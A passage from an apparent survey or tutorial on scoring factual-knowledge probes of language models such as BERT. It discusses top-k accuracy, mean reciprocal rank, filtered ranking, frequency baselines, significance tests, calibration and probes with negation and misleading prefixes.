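Prepositions, conjunctions, pronouns and auxiliary verbs were the easiest words to restore, and XLM-R-large, a multilingual model, could restore little else. The two collections contain different texts, which may explain part of the difference between the columns, but it can't easily explain why CommaLat beats LatinBERT on all words and does much worse on names. A model's score on running text therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will do on a probe about people and places. Even with five candidates instead of one, CommaLat restores fewer than 2 percent of the names.

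### Why ten?

Ten is a conventional cutoff, and no difference between tenth and eleventh place makes one answer known and the other unknown. Petroni and colleagues single out ten and a hundred from their curve, McCarthy uses five, and Lee and colleagues go up to 25. Researchers who restore Greek texts often use twenty. *Instruct-Tuning Pretrained Causal Language Models for Ancient Greek Papyrology and Epigraphy* (Cullhed, 2024) cites an earlier model for inscriptions, Ithaca, which scored 61.8 percent at one and 78.3 percent at twenty, while the human experts in that study scored 25.3 percent with their own restorations.

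The cut-off $k$ should be the number of answers that a person or program using the list will examine. If an editor reads three suggestions, accuracy at twenty is irrelevant. In most probes of factual knowledge nobody will use the list, so any single cut-off is arbitrary and a curve over many values of $k$ is better.

The curve contains the whole distribution of ranks. If $A_k$ is accuracy at $k$ and $A_0 = 0$, then $A_k - A_{k-1}$ is the share of items whose gold answer is exactly at rank $k$. The mean reciprocal rank follows directly:

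$$\text{MRR} = \sum_{k \ge 1} \frac{A_k - A_{k-1}}{k}$$

Accuracy at two or three values of k only loosely constrains how highly the correct answers rank. BERT's accuracy on T-REx is 32 percent at one, 60 percent at ten and 80 percent at a hundred, which is consistent with a mean reciprocal rank anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.48. The mean would be near the top of that range if most of the correct answers ranked second to tenth were second, and near the bottom if most were tenth.

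Which method does better can also depend on the cutoff. In the reranking experiment, Qwen's order was worse than the original at rank one but better at two and three, so a paper that reported only one of those cutoffs would have misled readers about which order was better.

Accuracy can never fall as $k$ grows, because a longer list keeps every answer that was already on it. A rising curve is therefore no achievement in itself, and it needs a baseline beside it. Krishna (2026), in *Forecasting Corpus-Sampling Disagreement in Masked Text Reconstruction*, measures the share of a baseline's errors that a predictor removes:

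$$R_k = 1 - \frac{1 - A_k}{1 - B_k}$$

Here $B_k$ is the baseline's accuracy at $k$. On T-REx at rank one, BERT-large scored 32.3 percent and the frequency baseline 22.0 percent, so $R_1$ is about 13 percent.

Krishna's predictor guesses a hidden token from counts of how often tokens occur near each other, and the baseline always ranks the most common tokens first. The predictor's accuracy rose with $k$, but its advantage over the baseline, measured by $R_k$, did not keep rising. On news articles, $R_k$ was highest at 32 and lower at 64. On Wikipedia text, it was lower at both 32 and 64 than at 16.

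## When is strict scoring too strict, and lenient scoring too lenient?

Accuracy at one is too strict when a blank has several true answers and the key lists only one. A model that ranks four true answers above every other word, but in random order, scores 25 percent, even though its first answer is always true.

Strict scoring is still too strict when each correct answer is tested as a separate item. Cao and colleagues note this problem in Hanna and Mareček's category test, where "orange" appears once with the gold answer "color" and once with "fruit". The model can rank only one answer first, so it can pass at most one of the two items.

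### Removing the other known answers

Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2013), in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, proposed the usual repair for programs that fill gaps in knowledge bases, and Petroni and colleagues adopted it for LAMA. Before ranking the gold answer $g$, the tester removes every other answer that the data list as true. If $K$ is the set of these other known answers, the filtered rank is

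$$r = 1 + |\{c \in C \setminus K : s(c) > s(g)\}|$$

where $C$ is the candidate set and $s$ the model's score. If the data contain all four answers in the example, each of them gets rank one when its turn comes, and accuracy at one rises from 25 to 100 percent.

The repair can't remove true answers that are missing from the data. If $u$ of them are missing, the gold answer is still ranked against them, and accuracy at one is $1/(1+u)$. That is 50 percent with one missing answer and 33 percent with two. With three missing, the repair has nothing to remove, so accuracy is 25 percent again.

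Moon, Kang and Ko (2026), in *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion*, asked a trained model which places are in Quebec, with the town of Rosemère as the gold answer. Rosemère ranked 146th. Removing 137 known answers moved it up to ninth, but seven of the eight names still above it are also in Quebec, so it would rank second with a complete answer key.

In *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022) asked a similar model which sports the 1956 Summer Olympics included. The answer key had only swimming and sailing, and both had a filtered rank of five. The four sports ranked above them (water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping) were also in those Games. Yang and colleagues added these four to the key, along with canoe sprint and cycling, which the model had ranked lower. Accuracy at one rose from 0 to 75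 percent, because six of the eight answers now had a filtered rank of one. Accuracy at ten was 100 percent with either key.

Missing answers can also hide differences between models. Let $N$ be the number of true answers to a query, $\beta$ the share of them missing from the key, and $\ell$ the share that the model places above all false answers. Yang and colleagues derive an approximation for the expected mean reciprocal rank:

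$$\text{MRR} \approx \frac{\ln \ell + \ln \beta + \ln(N+2) + 0.577}{\beta(N+1)}$$

With 50 true answers and half of them missing, a perfect model ($\ell = 1$) scores only about 0.15, and a model half as good scores about 0.12. This difference is so small that the weaker model can easily score higher by chance.

Lenient top-ten scoring fully makes up for an incomplete answer key only if fewer than ten true answers are missing. With 25 missing, a perfect model that orders the true answers at random has the gold answer in its top ten only 10/26 of the time, or 38 percent.

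### The frequency baseline at ten

Because there are only seven continents, a model that ranks their names above all other words gets 100 percent top-10 accuracy on any question whose answer is a continent, whatever order it puts them in. The score shows that the model recognises what kind of answer the sentence needs, but gives no evidence that it knows which continent any island or mountain is on.

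The same problem is harder to see when a relation has more answers. As an illustration, suppose that 50 answers follow a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common answer is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. A program that always lists the commonest answers first, without reading the seed word, has an accuracy at $k$ of

$$B_k = \frac{1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1k}{1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1{50}}$$

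This gives 22 percent at one and 65 percent at ten. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of answers.

| Possible answers | Baseline at one (%) | Baseline at ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27.8 | 81.4 |
| 50 | 22.2 | 65.1 |
| 150 | 17.9 | 52.4 |
| 1,000 | 13.4 | 39.1 |

T-REx relations in LAMA have about 150 distinct answers on average. Petroni and colleagues' frequency baseline scores 22.0 percent at one, but they plot accuracy for longer lists only for the language models. If T-REx answers were distributed roughly like those in the illustration, the baseline at ten would be between 50 and 65 percent. BERT-large's accuracy at ten, around 60 percent, might then be little better than that of a fixed list of common answers, or even worse. Real relations differ a lot in how unevenly their answers are distributed, so the only way to find out is to calculate the baseline. Anyone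 who reports accuracy at ten should also report the frequency baseline at ten.

Leaving out the baseline matters less when the possible answers are very varied. In *Finetuning LLMs for EvaCun 2025 Token Prediction Shared Task*, Jon and Bojar (2025) trained left-to-right models to restore missing words in Akkadian and Sumerian texts. A vote among 60 saved versions of their models ranked the correct word first in 26.9 percent of cases and in the top three in 37.7 percent. Always guessing the language's most common word was right 4 percent of the time. They give no top-three baseline, but if word frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, guessing the three most common words would score only about 7 percent, far below their result.

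A tester can also give more weight to facts about less common things. On the standard test set FB15k-237, the model TuckER beat another model, pLogicNet, by 0.353 to 0.324 when Moon and colleagues weighted all facts equally, but pLogicNet led by 0.110 to 0.098 under their strongest weighting towards rare facts. TuckER's advantage had come mostly from well-covered entities and relations.

### When two models change places

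Suppose model A has 40 percent top-1 accuracy and 45 percent top-10 accuracy, while model B has 30 and 70 percent. A is better for someone who wants a single answer, but B suits an editor who will read ten suggestions, because A's top ten omit the right answer more than half the time. If the 50-answer baseline above applied to this test, A would easily beat it on top-1 accuracy but fall 20 points short on top-10, so a fixed list of common answers would be a better shortlist than A's.

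Mean reciprocal rank combines all the ranks into one number, but it doesn't settle which model is better. Take 20 items with the following ranks for the gold answer:

- Model A ranks it first for eight items, fifth for one and fiftieth for eleven.
- Model B ranks it first for six items, at some rank $r$ from two to ten for eight, and fiftieth for six.

A's mean reciprocal rank is

$$\frac{8 \times 1 + 1 \times \frac15 + 11 \times \frac1{50}}{20} = 0.421$$

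and B's depends on $r$:

| $r$ | B's mean reciprocal rank | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.506 | B |
| 3 | 0.439 | B |
| 4 | 0.406 | A |
| 5 | 0.386 | A |
| 10 | 0.346 | A |

B has the same accuracy at one and at ten in every row. Mean reciprocal rank gives an answer ranked second half the credit of one ranked first, and an answer ranked tenth a tenth of the credit. This suits a user who reads down the list and may soon stop. Accuracy at ten is the better measure for an editor who always reads all ten suggestions, because that editor would lose little if the answer came tenth.

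Rankings of real models change in the same way. Moon and colleagues scored six knowledge-base models with a formula whose strictness they could adjust. On WN18RR, a test set of word relations, HousE came last at the strictest setting, which resembles mean reciprocal rank, and first at the most lenient, while RNNLogic fell from second place to last. RNNLogic had slightly more correct answers at ranks one and two, but HousE had many more at ranks three to 100.

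These measures became standard partly because knowledge bases rarely record false statements. According to *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (2022), testers would otherwise have to label some unknown statements as false, which biases any measure that counts false answers. Ranking only partly avoids this problem, because an unlisted true answer placed above the gold answer still lowers the gold answer's rank, as in the Quebec and Olympics examples.

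### How much of a difference is chance?

If a model has accuracy $A$ on $N$ independent items, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{N}}$$

The Greek model in *Logion* got 28 of 48 gaps right at rank one, or 58.3 percent, with a standard error of about 7 points. Its accuracy on many similar gaps could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 72 percent. Four times as many items would halve the standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 points for an accuracy of 50 percent on 164 items.

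When two models answer the same items, comparing their overall scores wastes information. An item that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, and a paired test takes this into account. Suppose two models answer 200 items as follows:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 92 | 8 |
| A wrong | 24 | 76 |

A scores 50 percent and B 58 percent. If each model had answered its own 200 items, the standard error of the 8-point difference would be about 5 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Because the models answered the same items, the standard error is only 2.8 points. McNemar's test uses only the 32 items on which one model was right and the other wrong. If the models were equally good, each would win about 16 of these on average, and a split at least as uneven as the observed 24 to 8 would occur only about 0.7 percent of the time. The test works equally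 well for accuracy at ten, where "right" means that the gold answer is in the top ten.

Extra templates don't count as extra items. Five templates for each of 500 facts give 2,500 results, and the formula with $N = 2{,}500$ gives a standard error of 1 point at 50 percent accuracy. If a model always gets either all five templates for a fact right or none, the true standard error is about 2.2 points, the same as for 500 items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) draws random samples of questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together, and measures how much the result varies. The same method works for facts and templates. For repeated answers to the same item, *evalci* (2026) warns that the correct standard error can be more than three times the usual estimate.

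### Choosing how many answers to keep

Accuracy at ten can be computed without deciding how many answers a question has. But a program that fills a knowledge base with the languages someone speaks has to accept some answers and reject the rest. Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2023), in *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models*, compared five ways of making this selection with BERT-large. They chose seven LAMA relations that often have several answers and collected the full set of answers from Wikidata for about 200 subjects per relation.

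BERT-large produced 500 candidates per subject, and the researchers removed function words and words of the wrong type, leaving about 120. They tuned each selection rule on one set of subjects and tested it on about 50 others per relation. The scores below are percentages.

| Rule | Words it keeps | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top k | The $k$ most probable | 54.1 | 50.8 | 49.5 |
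| Probability | All above a set probability | 57.9 | 59.2 | 47.4 |
| Cumulative probability | From the top down, while their sum stays within a limit | 43.8 | 51.1 | 34.4 |
| Count probe | As many as BERT predicts | 27.7 | 59.5 | 35.1 |
| Verification probe | Those for which BERT prefers "yes" to "no" | 9.1 | 45.3 | 8.0 |

The F1 scores are averages over individual subjects and relations, so they don't follow directly from the other two columns. The last two rules prompt BERT again, with text such as "Italy borders a total of ___ countries" or "Italy and France share a border? Answer: ___". Both failed, the first because BERT nearly always gave a count above ten, and the second because it rated "yes" more likely for almost every candidate.

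The top-k rule beats the probability rule overall because of one relation, people's occupations, where the probability rule kept far too many words and its F1 was only 6.1 percent. The probability rule did better on five of the other six relations.

Two examples from Petroni and colleagues show why a single threshold is hard to set. For "The official language of Mauritius is ___", BERT-large gave English about 55 percent, French 41 percent and the next word 0.2 percent. For "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___", the top five countries had between 3 and 5 percent each. A minimum probability of 10 percent keeps two languages for Mauritius but no countries for Kenya. A 10 percent limit on cumulative probability keeps two countries for Kenya but no languages for Mauritius, because English alone exceeds it. Singhania and colleagues therefore tuned their limits separately for each relation.

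Even with the best possible $k$ for each list, F1 would have been only 61.3 percent. BERT-large's lists lacked about 28 percent of the correct answers, and another 27 percent ranked below the best cut-off. Choosing templates by accuracy at one may also lead to poorer lists. For official languages, "People of [X] mostly speak in ___." worked best at rank one, but "___ is the main language of [X]." gave the best full list.

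### Five measures from one set of answers

Cao and colleagues (2024) tested how well models handle relations between words, such as categories, parts and opposites, and scored the same answers in five ways. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and Llama-3, in two sizes each. They also gave the 10,507 test sentences to 48 people. Four people answered each sentence, and each could write up to five words. The researchers combined the four people's answers into a ranked list to compare with the models' lists.

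Two of the measures use a set of gold answers for each seed word. *Soundness* is the share of sentences whose first answer is in the set, so "color" and "fruit" are both right for "orange". *Completeness* is the share of the set found in the top $k$ answers, where $k$ is the size of the set. People had a soundness of 0.90 for opposites and between 0.54 and 0.75 for the other relations. The best models reached 0.57 for opposites and mostly around 0.30 for the rest.

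Completeness, again excluding opposites, was lower for both people (0.38 to 0.50) and models (below 0.25). Large answer sets put people at a disadvantage on this measure. For words that name members of a category, the average set had about 20 answers, while the combined human lists averaged about seven words.

*Symmetry* checks whether a model that gives "cold" for "hot" also gives "hot" for "cold". With a cut-off of five, people scored 0.88 for opposites and 0.65 for synonyms, while Llama-70B scored 0.67 and 0.34. *Prototypicality* measures how closely a model's list matches the human one. Half of the score depends on having the same first answer and half on the order of the rest. No model exceeded 0.3 for categories, wholes or synonyms.

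The last measure, *distinguishability*, can catch mistakes that the other scores miss. For "A wall is a part of a ___", one of the paper's example lists begins "building, arch, partition, house". The first and fourth answers are right, so the list passes at top-1 and top-10. But an arch is part of a wall and a wall is a kind of partition, so "arch" and "partition" are both wrong, yet they rank above "house". Distinguishability is higher when words for the requested relation rank above words for other relations. On a summary scale with a maximum of 30, one point for each ordered pair of relations, people scored 21.3, BERT-base 7.5 and Llama-70B 12.3. A lenient score would miss much of this confusion because it ignores the other words in the list.

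### Scoring only the confident answers

A program that adds facts to a database may leave gaps, but it shouldn't add many errors, so Veseli and colleagues measured recall at 90 percent precision. If a test has 1,000 facts and a model can keep its 200 most confident predictions before precision falls below 90 percent, 180 of them are correct and recall is 18 percent. Veseli and colleagues object that accuracy at ten and mean reciprocal rank don't measure how precise the accepted answers would be.

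The table gives this score for BERT-large on LAMA and on WD-Known, Veseli and colleagues' random sample of 3.9 million Wikidata facts.

| Relation | LAMA (%) | WD-Known (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Native language | 68 | 61 |
| Manufacturer | 86 | 3 |
| Capital | 60 | 1 |
| Headquarters | 52 | 4 |
| Place of birth | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Nearly half of the answers in WD-Known have several tokens, which BERT can't produce in a single blank, so part of the drop comes from its vocabulary. LAMA also includes only subjects with Wikipedia pages. The score for birthplaces is very low even on LAMA. BERT-base ranked the right place first for 21.1 percent of them, but its confidence didn't separate these answers from the wrong ones.

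### Does confidence mark the right answers?

Kissling and colleagues examined this in 2026 with 21 left-to-right models and eight masked ones. They used softmax to turn each model's BEAR scores for the answer options into probabilities. The researchers then compared several ways of calculating confidence:

- the probability of the top answer
- the margin between the top two answers
- the average confidence in an answer over five templates, counting zero for each template that produced a different answer
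- the share of the five templates that produced the answer
- a score based on entropy, which is lower when the templates produce many different answers

For example, if three templates produce "Kampala" with probabilities of 80, 70 and 60 percent and two produce "Thimphu", the average confidence in Kampala is $(0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6)/5$, or 42 percent.

To measure the error, they sorted each model's answers by confidence into 20 groups of equal size and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points, and lower is better in the last three columns.

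| Model | Type | Accuracy | Error, top probability | Error, margin | Error, five templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Masked | 19.3 | 45.2 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | Masked | 21.1 | 44.1 | 29.1 | 14.4 |
| ModernBERT-large | Masked | 22.0 | 40.0 | 25.4 | 11.6 |
| OPT-350M | Left-to-right | 19.0 | 26.5 | 13.9 | 9.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | Left-to-right | 42.8 | 15.4 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Left-to-right | 62.2 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

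Averaging over templates gave the smallest error in most cases. OPT-350M and BERT-large are similar in size and accuracy, but with five templates BERT-large's error was about twice OPT-350M's. Kissling and colleagues think the main cause is the substitute sentence score that BEAR has to use for masked models.

A small error doesn't prove that confidence is useful. A model that is right 20 percent of the time and always reports 20 percent confidence has no error at all, but its confidence can't help anyone choose between its answers. The study therefore also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). With accuracy $a$, a constant confidence of $a$ has a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, which gives a useful comparison:

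| Model | Brier score, margin | Brier score, constant confidence |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.285 | 0.156 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.255 | 0.172 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.126 | 0.235 |

Lower is better here too. The margin was worse than the constant for all eight masked models, but much better for Llama-3.1-8B. This comparison is approximate because the accuracies are averages over templates. A masked model's confidence may still be useful, since a model can be far too confident overall and yet be more confident when it is right.

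Confidence is useful for sorting answers if accuracy rises when the least confident ones are dropped. With Gemma-7B, a left-to-right model, dropping all answers with an average confidence below 10 percent removed less than 30 percent of the data and raised accuracy by about 15 points. Veseli and colleagues' results suggest that BERT's confidence can be used to identify right answers for some relations, such as native language, but hardly at all for birthplaces.

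Models tended to be more overconfident when they had only a few answer options, and the error levelled off at around 15 to 20 options for masked models and the larger left-to-right ones. Adding words of doubt to the templates also changed the answers themselves. "Possibly" lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on average, and "I'm 0% confident that" by 5.6.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

| Purpose | Scoring rule | Report beside it |
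|---|---|---|
| Give one answer to a question | Accuracy at one, after removing other known answers | Frequency baseline at one |
| Offer a shortlist to a person or program | Accuracy at $k$, where $k$ is the number of answers the user will read | Frequency baseline at the same $k$ |
| Choose from a short closed list | Accuracy at one | Number of options and chance accuracy |
| Compare how two models rank answers | Accuracy at many values of $k$, or mean reciprocal rank | Paired test on the same items |
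| Find all the answers to a question | Precision, recall and F1, with the selection rule tuned on other facts | Best F1 possible for the same lists |
| Test knowledge of relations between words | Soundness and completeness, plus symmetry or distinguishability where relevant | Human scores on the same sentences |
| Add facts to a database automatically | Recall at 90 percent precision | Human check of facts the database lacks |
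| Decide which answers to trust | Accuracy of the answers kept at each confidence threshold | Share of answers dropped, and Brier score for a constant confidence |

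## Does a correct answer show that the model knows the fact?

A model can produce the right word without having learned the fact. For "The native language of Jean Marais is ___", BERT-base correctly answered "French". But it answered "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, another French actor with an Italian-sounding name, and "English" for Annick Alane, whose native language was also French. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) conclude in *E-BERT* that BERT relies heavily on how a name looks. If so, its correct answer for Jean Marais is weak evidence that it has learned anything about him.

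### Names that give the answer away

To measure this effect, Poerner and colleagues built LAMA-UHN ("unhelpful names"), a subset of LAMA without the easiest names. They first deleted every item whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". This removed 12 percent of all items and 81 percent of those about manufacturers. They then gave BERT each part of a person's name in a sentence such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". If the gold answer was among BERT's top three predictions for either part of the name, they deleted the item. This second filter removed 58 percent of the items about native language.

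The table shows accuracy at one on Google-RE and T-REx combined, in percent.

| Model | All items | Without answers contained in the name | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| BERT-large | 30.6 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| BERT-base, names replaced by vectors | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |

The drop for the first two models doesn't seem to come mainly from the remaining items being harder. In the version in the last row, a single vector learned from Wikipedia's text and links replaces the subject's name, so BERT can't read the name. Its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, which suggests that the remaining items are not much harder in themselves.

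The filters delete an item whenever a guess would work, even if the model has also learned the fact, so the 9 points that BERT-base lost don't measure how many answers it guessed. For example, BERT's training text may well have included the fact that Jean Marais spoke French.

On the T-REx part of LAMA-UHN, Zhong and colleagues report 21.8 percent for BERT-base with LAMA's templates, slightly below the frequency baseline's 23.8 percent. Some of those templates are faulty, which puts BERT at a disadvantage. Extra training on facts doesn't remove the problem. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists K-Adapter, a version of RoBERTa with such training, at 29.1 percent on T-REx and 23.0 percent on the filtered version.

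### Answers that follow from the template

A template can favour certain answers whatever the subject is. Cao, Lin and colleagues tested this with BERT-large in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021). They built WIKI-UNI, a set of Wikidata facts that covers the same 41 relations as the T-REx part of LAMA, but in which every answer within a relation appears equally often. A model that recalls facts should therefore spread its answers much more evenly on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA.

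| | LAMA (%) | WIKI-UNI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Items with the relation's most common gold answer | 22.0 | 1.7 |
| Items on which BERT-large gave its own most common answer | 31.1 | 27.1 |
| Accuracy at one | 30.4 | 16.5 |

BERT-large still gave its most common answer for over a quarter of the items, though that answer could be right for very few. Its accuracy fell by almost half. Cao, Lin and colleagues conclude that the earlier scores mostly measured how well the templates fit the distribution of answers in LAMA.

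The same table also supports a more favourable reading. BERT-large beat the best fixed guess by 8.3 points on LAMA and by 14.8 on WIKI-UNI. A fixed guess is rarely right on WIKI-UNI, so most of BERT-large's 16.5 percent there must depend on the subject in some way. Clues in the subjects' names may account for part of that, because WIKI-UNI doesn't filter them out. WIKI-UNI also has many rarer answers, which BERT has probably read about less often, so some of the lower score may reflect missing knowledge rather than the loss of lucky guesses.

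To find which answers a template favours by itself, they also masked the subject, as in "[MASK] was born in [MASK]", and looked at the predictions for the second blank. In more than half of the relations, these predictions correlated above 0.6 with BERT's answers to the complete WIKI-UNI items. A model that knew all the facts would show almost no correlation, because the true answers in WIKI-UNI are evenly spread. BERT-large seems to give the template's usual answers unless the subject leads it to a different one, and on LAMA these usual answers are often correct.

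A template can score higher than another even though it states the wrong relation. When the fact tested on LAMA was where someone worked, "[X] used to work in ___" scored 11.0 percent and "[X] was born in ___" scored 40.3 percent. If the second template produces "Paris" for someone who worked in Paris but was born in Lyon, the scoring program counts a false sentence as a correct answer.

Trained templates can also pick up answers from their training facts. Zhong and colleagues measured how much those facts give away by using them to predict LAMA's answers without any language model. Always giving the most common answer in the training facts scored 17.3 percent. They also used a Naive Bayes classifier, which combines that frequency with the words of the subject's name:

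$$P(o \mid s, r) = P(o \mid r)\prod_{i} P(o \mid w_i)$$

Here $o$ is a possible answer, $s$ the subject, $r$ the relation and $w_i$ the tokens of the subject's name. The classifier chooses the answer with the highest value. It scored 24.6 percent, compared with 31.1 percent for BERT-base with hand-written templates. On the relation "member of" it scored 59.6 percent, apparently by learning that any subject with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA.

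Unlike OptiPrompt, AutoPrompt got no answers right on a network with random weights. But it did get some right when only BERT's input vectors were random, and it exploits the training facts more easily with the real BERT, so its correct answers there may not show that BERT knows the facts. For the office a person held, AutoPrompt found a template containing "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated". With this template, BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test.

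A fact is "hard" if Zhong and colleagues' control models could not predict it. With hand-written templates, BERT-base's accuracy on hard facts varied greatly between relations. It got 62.1 percent of the 700 hard facts about capitals right, but only 14.4 percent of the 843 about places of birth. The control models learned almost nothing about capitals from other countries' capitals, so BERT must have learned most of these pairs from its training text. There is much less reason to trust a correct answer about a birthplace.

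### Associations between names

BERT could have learned that two names go together without learning how they are related. Dufter and colleagues found that fastText, which ignores the template and only matches word vectors, slightly outscored BERT-base on T-REx when both chose from a list of answers of the right type. They also compared the two on LAMA-UHN, where fastText scored 33.4 percent and BERT-base 30.7. LAMA-UHN leaves out the T-REx facts that are easy to guess from the names. Both scores are 8 to 9 points lower than on all of T-REx, so fastText, like BERT, benefits from names that hint at the answer.

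The two methods make different mistakes. BERT-base relied more on common answers. Out of about 151 possible answers per relation, it used 85 on average, while fastText used 119. When the researchers left out items with the relation's most common answer, BERT's accuracy fell to 35.7 percent and fastText's rose to 42.5 percent. But BERT's accuracy held steady for subjects with long names, while the accuracy of fastText with the same vocabulary dropped. BERT combines the pieces of a name much better than a simple average does.

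Dufter and colleagues suggest that BERT may answer such items mainly from associations between names. Similar scores can't establish that, since two methods can reach 40 percent in different ways. A stricter test would use people who were born in one city and died in another, and ask for both places with the same list of possible cities. A method that ignores the relation would have to give the same answer to both questions, so it would get at least one wrong.

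### Adding "not"

BERT-base and BERT-large appear to succeed on the category test in *What BERT is not*, with the correct category among their top five predictions for every noun. When the top prediction was wrong, it always repeated the noun, as in "A daisy is a daisy". Both models also gave true completions a higher probability than false ones for every noun. But when Ettinger added "not", both gave the false completion the higher probability every time, for example ranking "A robin is not a bird" above "A robin is not a tree".

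The test also has longer items, in which the answer depends on more than a link between two words. In one set, the first sentence describes a situation and the second ends in the blank. In another, the model has to fill in the verb in phrases such as "which customer the waitress had ___", where the expected answer is "served".

| Items | Base, at one | Large, at one | Base, at five | Large, at five |
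|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category of a noun (18) | 38.9 | 44.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Two sentences (34) | 23.5 | 35.3 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| Two sentences, words of the first shuffled | 14.1 | 17.4 | 36.1 | 39.2 |
| Who did what to whom (88) | 14.8 | 13.6 | 27.3 | 37.5 |

People gave the expected word 74 percent of the time on the original version of the two-sentence test, so they agree on the answer far more than BERT's scores suggest. In one item, Pablo needs to cut lumber for shelves and asks to borrow something from his neighbour. BERT-large's top five predictions were "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment". People do borrow cars, but these answers don't reflect Pablo's need to cut lumber.

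Shuffling the words of the first sentence cut accuracy, so both models used its word order. But they still got some shuffled items right, often ones with a telltale word such as "touchdown" for "football". An association between two words was probably enough to answer these.

Word order also affected the predictions in the other set. When the roles were reversed ("which waitress the customer had ___"), BERT-large still ranked "served" first, but with a probability 60 percentage points lower. The model gave the verb a higher probability in the right order for 86.4 percent of the items.

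"Not" sometimes changes BERT's answers. Ettinger tested a few sentences that people might plausibly say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". BERT-large ranked the true completion above the false one in all the natural negative sentences and in none of the less natural ones. Each group had only about eight sentences. Ettinger thinks BERT does well on the natural ones because similar statements are common in its training text, which would make them another case of familiar wording.

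Kassner and Schütze ran a much larger test in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. They added a negation to LAMA's templates and compared the top answers with and without it. BERT-large gave the same answer for 45.0 percent of the N-to-1 facts in T-REx, and the larger ELMo model did so for 89.4 percent. BERT-large gave "fly" a probability of about 61 percent after "Birds can" and 74 percent after "Birds cannot". Results were again better for capitals, where the answer stayed the same for only 22.7 percent. After "The capital of X is not", BERT tended to predict words such as "listed" or "known", which make sensible sentences.

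When BERT completes "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", it may still have the fact that birds fly. If anything, the error shows a strong link between the two words. But it also shows that a model can rank a completion highly without distinguishing the statement from its denial. Kassner and Schütze suspect that negated sentences are too rare in the training text, but rarity can't be the full explanation. They trained a new model with BERT-base's design on an artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It reproduced about 90 percent of the sentences it had seen, but correctly completed only about 20 percent of new ones, even though these followed from the others. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it labeled every test sentence correctly, so the design can handle "not", although predicting missing words did not teach it to.

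### Misleading words before the sentence

The same paper put a wrong answer and a question mark in front of items that BERT-large had answered correctly. After "Talk? Birds can", the model gave "talk" a probability of about 82 percent and "fly" about 8 percent. Kassner and Schütze varied how misleading the added word was. For "Munich is located in ___", they used a random word ("Dinosaurs?"), an answer to another item ("Somalia?"), or a word that BERT had ranked highly for this item ("Prussia?"). In a fourth version, 20 short neutral sentences separated "Prussia?" from the item. Accuracy without the added word is 100 percent, and the table shows how many points it fell in each version.

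| Source | Items | Random word | Answer to another item | Highly ranked wrong answer | The same, 20 sentences earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx, capitals | 661 | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| T-REx, N-to-1 | 7,034 | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| T-REx, N-to-M | 2,774 | 26.6 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
| Google-RE, place of birth | 386 | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| ConceptNet | 146 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 |

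Adding a single wrong answer to the prompt changed nearly all of BERT's correct birthplace predictions in Google-RE to wrong ones. For Anatoly Alexine, BERT originally gave about 30 percent probability to Moscow, the right answer, and 20 percent to Kiev. A lead that small is easy to reverse, and adding "Kiev?" raised Kiev to almost 100 percent. Correct answers about capitals were the hardest to change, which fits the other evidence that BERT has learned many capitals.

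However, the added word doesn't erase the association. Kassner and Schütze give eight misprimed examples for BERT-large, and the right answer is still among the top three in seven of them. Accuracy at one counts a right answer ranked second or third as a failure. These results suggest that BERT's ranking depends heavily on nearby words, so a model that ranks the right answer first in a bare template may not do so in running text.

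### Singular and plural

In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) extended Ettinger's 18 nouns to 576 in the same nine categories. They tested BERT, probably BERT-base, since its accuracy on the original nouns is identical to BERT-base's. Out of the full vocabulary, BERT ranked the right category first for 23.1 percent of the nouns and in the top five for 49.0 percent. Its perfect top-five accuracy on Ettinger's set had therefore depended a good deal on the choice of nouns.

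To compare singular and plural, they let the model choose only among the nine categories. They also tried a version with just the noun and the blank ("robin ___"), and they tested word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. Word2vec picks the category whose vector is closest to the noun's. The figures are percentages.

| Method | Singular | Plural | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
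| BERT, full sentence | 67.5 | 44.1 | 36.6 |
| BERT, noun and blank only | 30.6 | 39.8 | 20.7 |
| word2vec | 60.6 | 54.7 | 43.8 |
| Most common category | 22.9 | 22.9 | 22.9 |

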